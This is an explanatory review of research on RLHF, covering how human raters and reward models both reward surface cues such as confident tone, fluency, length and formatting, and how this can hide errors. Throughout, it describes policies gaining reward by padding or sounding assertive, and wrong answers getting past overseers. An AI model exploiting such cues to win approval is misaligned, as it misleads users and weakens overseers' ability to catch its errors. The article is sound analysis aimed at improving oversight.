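# When human raters and AI models rely on the same surface cues

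## What surface cues are and how shared reliance on them can hide errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on human raters' judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, as with most chatbot requests. Raters typically see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is best.

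Surface cues are features of an answer that are easy to perceive or produce but only loosely connected with its correctness, such as how sure it sounds, how smoothly it reads, how long it is, and whether it has headings and bullet points. A rater can see these at a glance, but may have to look up a source, run code or redo a calculation to find out whether the answer is correct. The cues still have some connection with correctness, because a longer answer has room for more facts and people who know a subject often write about it fluently.

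If a model can learn the cues more easily than it can learn to answer correctly, training may reward wrong answers that look good, and the errors raters face may become harder to see. Adding another overseer (a second rater, or an AI model that judges outputs) helps little if that overseer relies on the same cues, because both will miss the same mistakes. These are separate empirical claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

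### From ratings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked the model's own outputs on some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability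 distribution over answers to each prompt.

An earlier OpenAI experiment has the mathematics in a simple form. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to choose the best of four texts. If the reward model gives text i the score rᵢ, the probability it assigns to a labeler choosing text b is

e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)),

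and training raises this probability for the choices that labelers actually made. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. Whatever moved the labelers, whether accuracy or tone, can move the score. The policy then maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the language model before this stage. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A small β makes drift cheap and so allows strong optimisation pressure, meaning a strong push towards whatever the reward model scores highly. In a test with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that policies further from the original earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

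A choice between answers is also only a relative judgement. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how companies collect such comparisons, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only beat the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may be wrong. Raters may then have little besides style to choose by. Lambert warns that biases in the data, such as a preference for verbosity or certain formatting, can easily pass to the final model. How much current models depend on human ratings rather than AI feedback is not public.

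Human ratings are still useful despite these problems. InstructGPT, which was trained using human ratings, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around questions that invite false answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

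Ziegler and colleagues found a case in which labelers and model may have converged on a shortcut. Their summarisation models became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written. Copying is an easy way for a model to stay accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Copying may also be easy to spot, and the researchers suspected that some labelers checked for it as a fast way to judge accuracy. Copying did go with accuracy, so the harm was modest, but high scores from those labelers could not show that the summaries were good.

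Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the rating and optimisation steps, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy. Ziegler and colleagues did so for summarisation, retraining the reward model 19 times as new labels arrived. Raters in such a loop judge outputs from a model that earlier ratings have shaped.

### Why raters use cues that cost little to check

Raters often work under time pressure. A rater of Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time per task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, according to the extract in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Google replied, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such feedback helps it measure its systems but does not directly affect its models, so her account illustrates working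 conditions but doesn't prove that rushed ratings affect training. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These are workers' own reports, published by a union.

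In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 Americans judge 32 news headlines as true or false, half of them with a limit of six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Time pressure made participants worse at telling true from false, but no more inclined to answer "true". The researchers cite the usual explanations, which are that people under time pressure search for less information, process it less systematically and may fall back on simple rules that use a few cues. Such rules can work well where the cues are informative.

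Surface cues can raise people's trust in an AI answer even when they are unreliable signs of correctness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the explanation that came with a model's answer and asked 179 people how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised confidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants gave the correct one the higher confidence about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the answer alone; guessing would give 50%. Most participants had no expertise in the questions, and the models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment still isolates the effect of explanation length.

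Even the look of a text can affect whether readers believe it. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed statements in either black or hard-to-read yellow on a white background. Readers judged the legible statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the hard-to-read ones at chance. By contrast, *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, a pair of preregistered experiments, found that how easily people came up with reasons to trust or distrust a headline did not affect how credible they found it, even under time pressure. Writing down reasons may have made participants think carefully enough to cancel the effect of ease, which suggests that task design can change how much raters rely on such cues.

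Spending more time on a claim does not guarantee a correct judgement. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with or without AI help. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.099, and average confidence in wrong judgements exceeded 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may spend longer on harder claims, which would mask a benefit from time.

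### Why neural networks rely on easy features

Neural networks can also learn to rely on surface cues, even without time pressure. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one we want the network to use.

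The researchers built artificial data so they could vary how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was. Each example had a core feature, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was equally or less reliable. They combined both in a 100-number input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because it carries some information. When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut matched the label only 85% of the time but had 64 times the core feature's scale, the networks still relied on it more than the best classifier would, on average over ten runs. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and linear models had almost none.

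A theorem for a simplified two-layer network shows how a difference in scale between two features can outweigh a difference in predictivity. Let a be a feature's scale in the input and μ the distance by which it separates the two classes, which grows with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scales, but a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so under the proof's approximations, the ReLU network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is about 1.24 times the other's.

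Image classifiers behaved similarly. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise types of bird and found that it relied on the background more than the background's power to predict the bird type justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual settings.

Applying this to language takes care because availability has no agreed mathematical definition, as Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more*, and what is easy for a network need not be easy for a person. Paren trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on artificial features of graded difficulty. The transformers handled noisy labels well but had trouble learning complex, highly predictive features, even with plenty of data. Measuring length only requires counting, and bullet points can be detected locally, while the validity of an argument depends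 on how its steps fit together. Surface cues are therefore plausibly highly available to reward models and policies. Measurements on those models are needed to establish whether a particular cue is highly available and whether raters reward it too.

### Carry-over, amplification and compounding

Three claims about what happens next are easy to run together:

- Carry-over: a bias of the raters reappears in the reward model or the policy.
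- Amplification: the bias is stronger in the reward model or the policy than in the ratings.
- Compounding: after training, raters accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers than before.

Researchers must show raters a trained model's answers to establish compounding, because compounding concerns people, whereas carry-over and amplification are properties of models.

*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a paper on the automatic marking of language tests, gives a usable criterion for amplification. A marking model has a shortcut if its scores correlate more strongly with some proxy, such as length, than the human scores do. If the two correlations are equal, there is only carry-over.

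An experiment outside RLHF shows that a model can either carry over a bias in its training labels or amplify it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this bias, answering "sad" 65% of the time. The researchers then trained the network on correct labels, after switching just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias. The network's bias was also 3 points, so it carried over the bias without amplifying it. When the labels were random with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", the network answered "sad" every time.

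Whether a model amplifies its raters' bias depends on how noisy their labels are. If the labels contain little else to learn from, the most accurate prediction is the more common label. This matters for RLHF because ratings are noisy. On summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers 46% of the time in a four-way choice, where chance would give 25%. Hurried raters can therefore contribute to amplification even if they are no more biased than careful ones.

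Glickman and Sharot then showed the network's verdicts to new participants. The share of "sad" verdicts among the participants' own first answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3%, and reached 61% by the last block. The participants were copying a bias from the AI's stated verdicts, which resembles compounding but differs from failing to spot errors in a polished answer. The experiment also did not measure how many wrong answers they accepted.

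For that, one identity is enough:

accepted errors = error rate × false positive rate

The error rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of those wrong answers that an overseer accepts as correct. Multiplying the two gives accepted errors as a share of all answers. If a model is wrong 40% of the time and raters accept 30% of its wrong answers, 12% of all answers are accepted errors. If training then halves the error rate to 20% and doubles the false positive rate to 60%, the share is still 12%, even though the model has improved and raters have become worse at catching its mistakes. Compounding means a rise in the false positive rate, whatever happens to the error rate.

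### When two overseers accept the same false claim

A natural response is to add a second check. How much it adds depends on whether the two overseers make their mistakes on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates and ρ is the error correlation, that is, the correlation between the two overseers' mistakes on false claims. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The remainder is the covariance of the mistakes.

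If two overseers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 8 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), so 12% get past both. The overlap can't exceed the lower of the two false positive rates, here 20%, which it reaches when the overseers fail on exactly the same claims. The second overseer therefore exposes 80% of the first one's errors under independence, 40% at a correlation of 0.5 and none when their errors fully overlap. An observer who sees only that both said "correct" cannot tell these cases apart. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of probes on AI models' internal states, correlations between models averaged 0.26 to 0.42.

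A shared cue is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of a model's false answers are polished and the rest are clumsy. Two overseers who never influence each other each accept 80% of the polished answers and 5% of the clumsy ones, so each has a false positive rate of 20%. Both accept 64% of the polished answers and 0.25% of the clumsy ones, or 13% of all false answers, which gives a correlation of about 0.56.

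If training then makes every false answer polished, each overseer accepts 80% of the false answers, and 64% are accepted by both. The blind spot is now almost five times as large, even though the error correlation has dropped to zero because polish no longer varies between answers. A low error correlation is therefore reassuring only when false positive rates are also low.

### What would count against compounding

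The compounding thesis predicts that comparable raters, with the same time and tools, will accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers after training than before. If a study large enough to detect a meaningful rise found that this share, the false positive rate, stayed level or fell, that would be direct evidence against the thesis. This evidence would be strongest if training had visibly strengthened a surface cue, because that is where the thesis predicts harm.

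The measured false positive rate could also rise without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. A model that errs equally often on both kinds has a false positive rate of 40%. If training removes all its errors on easy questions, the rate rises to 60%. A fair comparison therefore uses wrong answers to the same questions, and a rise that disappeared under that comparison would not support the thesis. Acceptance of correct answers matters too. If it rose by as much, the cause may be more lenient raters rather than errors that are harder to recognise.

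Raters might also adapt. Glickman and Sharot's first group answered "sad" 57% of the time in the opening block and 52% afterwards, with no AI involved, so people can become less biased with practice. If raters learned to discount length or confidence as models produced more of it, the false positive rate might rise for a while and then fall.

A drop in the error rate neither supports nor refutes the claim that shared reliance on surface cues can hide errors. InstructGPT's rate of made-up content fell from 41% to 21%, a real gain. The share of fabrications that raters miss would have to nearly double before more got past them in total. But the drop doesn't show whether the remaining fabrications were easier or harder to catch.

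## Confident wording and the errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early controlled test of whether an answer's tone hides errors from raters. The first study measured how much factual errors lower raters' overall scores. The second varied the tone of the answers and looked at which errors raters missed. The language models are long outdated, but the experiments are mainly about the raters.

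### How much factual errors count

The first study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest as references. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

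Hosking and colleagues then used lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to predict the overall score from the errors. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result does not show that raters ignore them.

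This regression included only factual errors that someone in the first group had spotted, so the low weight applies to errors that crowdworkers could find. The people giving overall scores may have missed them, because their instructions did not mention checking facts, while the first group was told to use Google or Wikipedia. The first group also gave overall scores, and for almost every error type these followed the marked errors more closely than the other raters' scores did. Having raters look for errors first can therefore change what their overall scores measure.

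### Answers to the wrong question

To check raters' attention, the researchers mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. A rater might see a request for a recipe followed by sound advice on fixing a tap. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

These answers also test whether raters can judge one criterion at a time. Changing the prompt can make an answer irrelevant without making its facts false, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, although marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression, which then influences each separate judgement.

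If so, asking raters about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem of vague overall scores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in the history of machine translation, where scores for separate criteria still correlated with each other. That correlation could simply mean that good translations tend to be good in several ways. The mismatched answers are better evidence because the swap changes an answer's relevance without changing its facts.

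Some of the extra marks for factual errors in the summaries may have a more innocent explanation. A rater can check a summary against the article in the prompt, but not if the prompt contains a different article.

### The same tasks in a different tone

For the second study, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The other two were to use simple language and to use complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked errors in them, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

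A style instruction can also change how many mistakes a model makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples themselves for each error type, as an estimate of the true error rates. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
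| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. These figures imply that crowdworkers accepted at least 43% of the wrong answers in the cautious style, 79% at baseline and 91% in the assertive style, even if every error they marked was real. Misrepresentations of the request followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%, compared with 8.5% and 14.6% of cautious answers.

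The percentages are imprecise. The 300 examples are split across five styles, about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also combined several crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common one. An error that only one person caught therefore counts as missed, so individual raters may have done better than the table indicates.

A more serious worry is that the experts were the paper's authors. They knew the hypothesis and could tell which answers sounded assertive. If they searched those answers harder for mistakes, they would have widened the gap. The crowdworkers' own marks partly counter this objection. According to Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so they had fewer opportunities to be wrong. Yet crowdworkers marked errors in more than three times as many cautious answers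 as assertive ones. Without a bias towards assertive wording, the assertive answers would have to have been far more accurate, and nothing in the experts' checks suggests that they were.

The cautious answers are still hard to compare with the others, because the cautious style raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and dropping the refusals leaves a different mix of tasks. The baseline and assertive answers are easier to compare, and crowdworkers marked half as many errors in the assertive ones, with no sign that real errors had fallen.

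Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones, so it would have been reasonable to trust the complex answers slightly more.

### From ratings to training

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. If raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, training a model on their scores could make it more assertive. But good answers may simply sound more assured, and Hosking and colleagues say that the causal direction is hard to determine. The wording of their question makes this harder, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality.

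Hidden instructions to sound assertive raised quality scores slightly, and instructions to sound cautious produced the lowest scores. However, a model that pretends not to know a topic may give a worse answer as well as a less confident one. When Cohere's Command 52B was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin.

The evidence about training itself is weaker. At a given level of perceived quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B. But Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, and the two models differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could explain the gap. Two of the paper's three authors also worked at Cohere. The paper calls the result preliminary and suggests repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. It shows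 a bias in raters but leaves open whether training passes that bias on to the model.

Later writing often states this more firmly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that reward modelling tends to favour certainty over accuracy and that human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct. It cites earlier work for this and is not a training experiment. Models may also have learned misplaced confidence before anyone rated them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) mentions question-and-answer text from online forums as a suspected source, along with preference training.

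### When fluency and confidence are good evidence

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a statement. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* reports an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which 229 students judged claims about which country a city is in. The students judged claims true slightly more often when the text was easy to see, an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. Having encountered a statement before has a larger effect, about 0.5 in a meta-analysis that *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports. Wording can also affect belief, since people find an aphorism more believable when it rhymes.

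Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that relying on fluency can be reasonable. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) p(true) / [p(fluent | true) p(true) + p(fluent | false) p(false)].

They consider statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals p(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, believing fluent statements is right more often than not. In their example, 90% of fluent statements are true and a person judges 60% of them true, so 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the judgements are correct.

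By the same algebra, fluency cannot help raters tell true statements from false ones if both are equally fluent. When a model writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones, raters can still consider how often the model is right in general, but the smoothness of a particular answer gives them no further information.

A rater's own knowledge could make ease of processing a more useful cue to truth. In the five experiments of *Truth feels easy*, with 712 participants in all, people found statements they knew to be true easier to process than ones they knew to be false. This helps little with an unfamiliar subject, because the extra ease depends on already knowing whether the statement is true.

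Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, asked pairs of students to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and paid them most if they agreed on the right one. One member of each pair had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence. Those with strong evidence reported an average confidence of 84 out of 100, compared with 68 for their partners. Both members chose the answer that the strong evidence favoured on 86% of trials, and both chose the other answer on only 8%. A further experiment found similar effects in face-to-face conversation and instant messaging, so people can convey confidence without a voice or a face.

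Following the more confident person worked well here because the partners wanted the same outcome and their confidence rose with their knowledge. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer, whose confidence should count for less because the dealer and the customer want different things. In the visual task of *Does interaction matter?*, adopting the more confident person's judgement was as accurate as discussion when two people were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they were not. If training makes a model sound surer without giving it more knowledge, its confidence is no longer the kind of signal that made deferring work for the students.

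People can learn to discount misplaced confidence. Adults in the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* distrusted poorly calibrated informants, whose confidence did not match their accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes the design, in which two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only about the correct fact. Adults later believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong, but those who had to do a second task at the same time believed the one who was always confident.

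MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they get evidence about how well it matches a speaker's accuracy. People can unlearn their trust in fluency in a similar way. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants who first saw a series in which every easy-to-read statement was false later judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Both corrections depend on finding out which statements were wrong, so raters who never find out can't learn to make them. Hurried raters may resemble the adults with a second task.

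### How people respond to confident AI answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that recent models still gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, meaning words that signal uncertainty. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%). But given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, someone judging by hedges alone would identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

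Rathi and colleagues measured how much people rely on an AI's wording alone. They recruited 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. People tend to rely even more on plain statements that don't express any level of certainty.

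The researchers multiplied these reliance rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong in a separate multiple-choice test. For GPT-4o in English, 66.3% reliance and an 11.3% error rate give a 7.5% chance that a person relies on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the figure was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. These are projections combining two sets of questions. The experiment cannot show whether confident wording would have stopped participants from noticing an error, because they never saw the answers.

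When people see an AI's advice, the AI's stated certainty may affect them only slightly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed errors. The researchers showed 210 participants recorded exchanges from a puzzle game, in one of five versions, and asked what they would do next. In the game, a person describes a piece, and the AI (GPT-4.1) picks one, places it and reports back. The person normally can't see the AI's board. Only 36% of the AI's choices were correct.

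| What participants saw | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
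| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Adding a description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, though the AI seemed just as confident. People could resist a confident tone when they had something to check it against.

The two hedged versions made the AI seem about equally unsure but had quite different effects. In one, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no deployed system could do. In the other, the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, and they lowered acceptance of correct moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7, compared with the description alone. The AI's uncertainty was barely better than chance at flagging its mistakes, so these hedges often cast doubt on correct moves.

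## Length and formatting in human preferences and reward models

Raters' preference for long, structured answers can affect training only if the reward model learns it. The reward model may learn it at its original strength or exaggerate it. The difference matters because people are unlikely to notice a preference that matches their own, but can object to one that is stronger.

### The longer answer in preference data

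*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three open datasets. Papers still repeat these figures, but only the first dataset, WebGPT, consists of human raters' comparisons. The second infers preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and the third pairs answers that a language model was told to make better or worse. The figure for human raters is therefore 55.7%, a weak tendency to prefer the longer answer.

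Reward models trained on these datasets favored longer answers much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward correlated at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for the synthetic data. If length and reward were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.72 would mean the reward model scored the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time. The comparison with 55.7% is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers.

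Noisy labels would have produced some of this jump anyway, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. The WebGPT reward model also seems to have learned little besides length. It predicted 61.5% of the human choices, but when Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data for length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing.

The policy also learned to write longer answers. After training on WebGPT, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average reward rose by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02. On Stack Exchange questions, about half of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length.

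Singhal and colleagues replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were AI models simulating people, and they may favour length themselves. The models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so these results are best treated as evidence about models of that time.

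The chatbot answers that people prefer also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%.

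### Adding one feature at a time

Such counts can't show whether people like length itself, because longer answers often contain more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They studied five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

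For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting can itself affect an answer's score. The rewrites can still change more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer version also gains details about jogging and cortisol.

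Four reward models scored the pairs. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Judging vagueness required technical knowledge, so three of the paper's authors voted on those pairs.

Let Rᵢ be the version of answer i without the feature, R′ᵢ the version with it, and r the reward model's score. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority preferred R′ᵢ and 0 otherwise. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The two measures are

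skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(R′ᵢ) > r(Rᵢ)]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[r(R′ᵢ) > r(Rᵢ)] − hᵢ|.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the version with the feature. It should match the share in which people favour that version, rather than 50%, since people may have good reasons to like a feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree, and it averaged 39.4% across the five features.

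| Added feature | Reward models favoured it | Human majority favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |

The rate of disagreement varied widely around the average. The reward models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs for structure, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. They could also favour a feature at similar rates and still disagree on particular pairs. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, yet conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

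Some of this conflict probably comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three voters agree and 2/3 when the vote splits two to one. Three people voting at random would average 75% on this measure, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie, as these voters could. The length pairs scored 71.9%, so the voters hardly agreed on which padded answers were better, and even an excellent reward model would often have conflicted with the majority. The overall human rate of 33.7% is more reliable, though it comes from just 89 pairs.

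The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature with which answer won. The correlation averaged −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for a strong reward model's labels. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this comparison ignores the signs. On average, people mildly disliked these features when GPT-4o added them, while the reward model favoured them.

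### Exaggeration or a misread preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 pairs sampled from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for answers containing jargon was 54.4%.

The reward models' 89.5% for structure is higher than the rate in their training labels but matches people's choices in the controlled pairs. Their 47.5% for jargon is no higher than the rate in the labels. The models' preferences don't reflect the test voters' clear dislike of needless jargon, and "exaggeration" describes that difference poorly.

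A plausible explanation is that people reward the substance that tends to accompany a feature such as length. Their labels on ordinary answers therefore favour length and sometimes jargon, and a reward model can predict those labels from the feature alone. When a rewrite adds the feature without the substance, the reward model still gives the answer a higher score, but people no longer favour it. This would also explain why Chatbot Arena users tend to choose longer answers, while the voters in the experiment rejected most of the padded ones.

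A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from which they had removed answers containing bold text or lists. A reward model trained on these preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 57.5% of the time. They then added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the bold version was always preferred, and the rate rose to 88%. Adding the same share of list pairs raised the rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeats the experiment with both kinds of pair at once and reports rates of 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists.

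These experiments show how easily a reward model learns a preference from its training labels, but they don't show that it amplifies the preference. The added labels always favoured formatting, and the two answers differed in nothing else, so the pattern was unusually clear. Real raters are less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to train a version of Llama 3 that already favoured bold text and lists, the model used them even more.

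### Repair with counterfactual data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with additional training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The originally chosen answer remained the preferred one. A reward model that overvalues padding will rank some of these new pairs wrongly, and training on them lowers the score it gives to padding.

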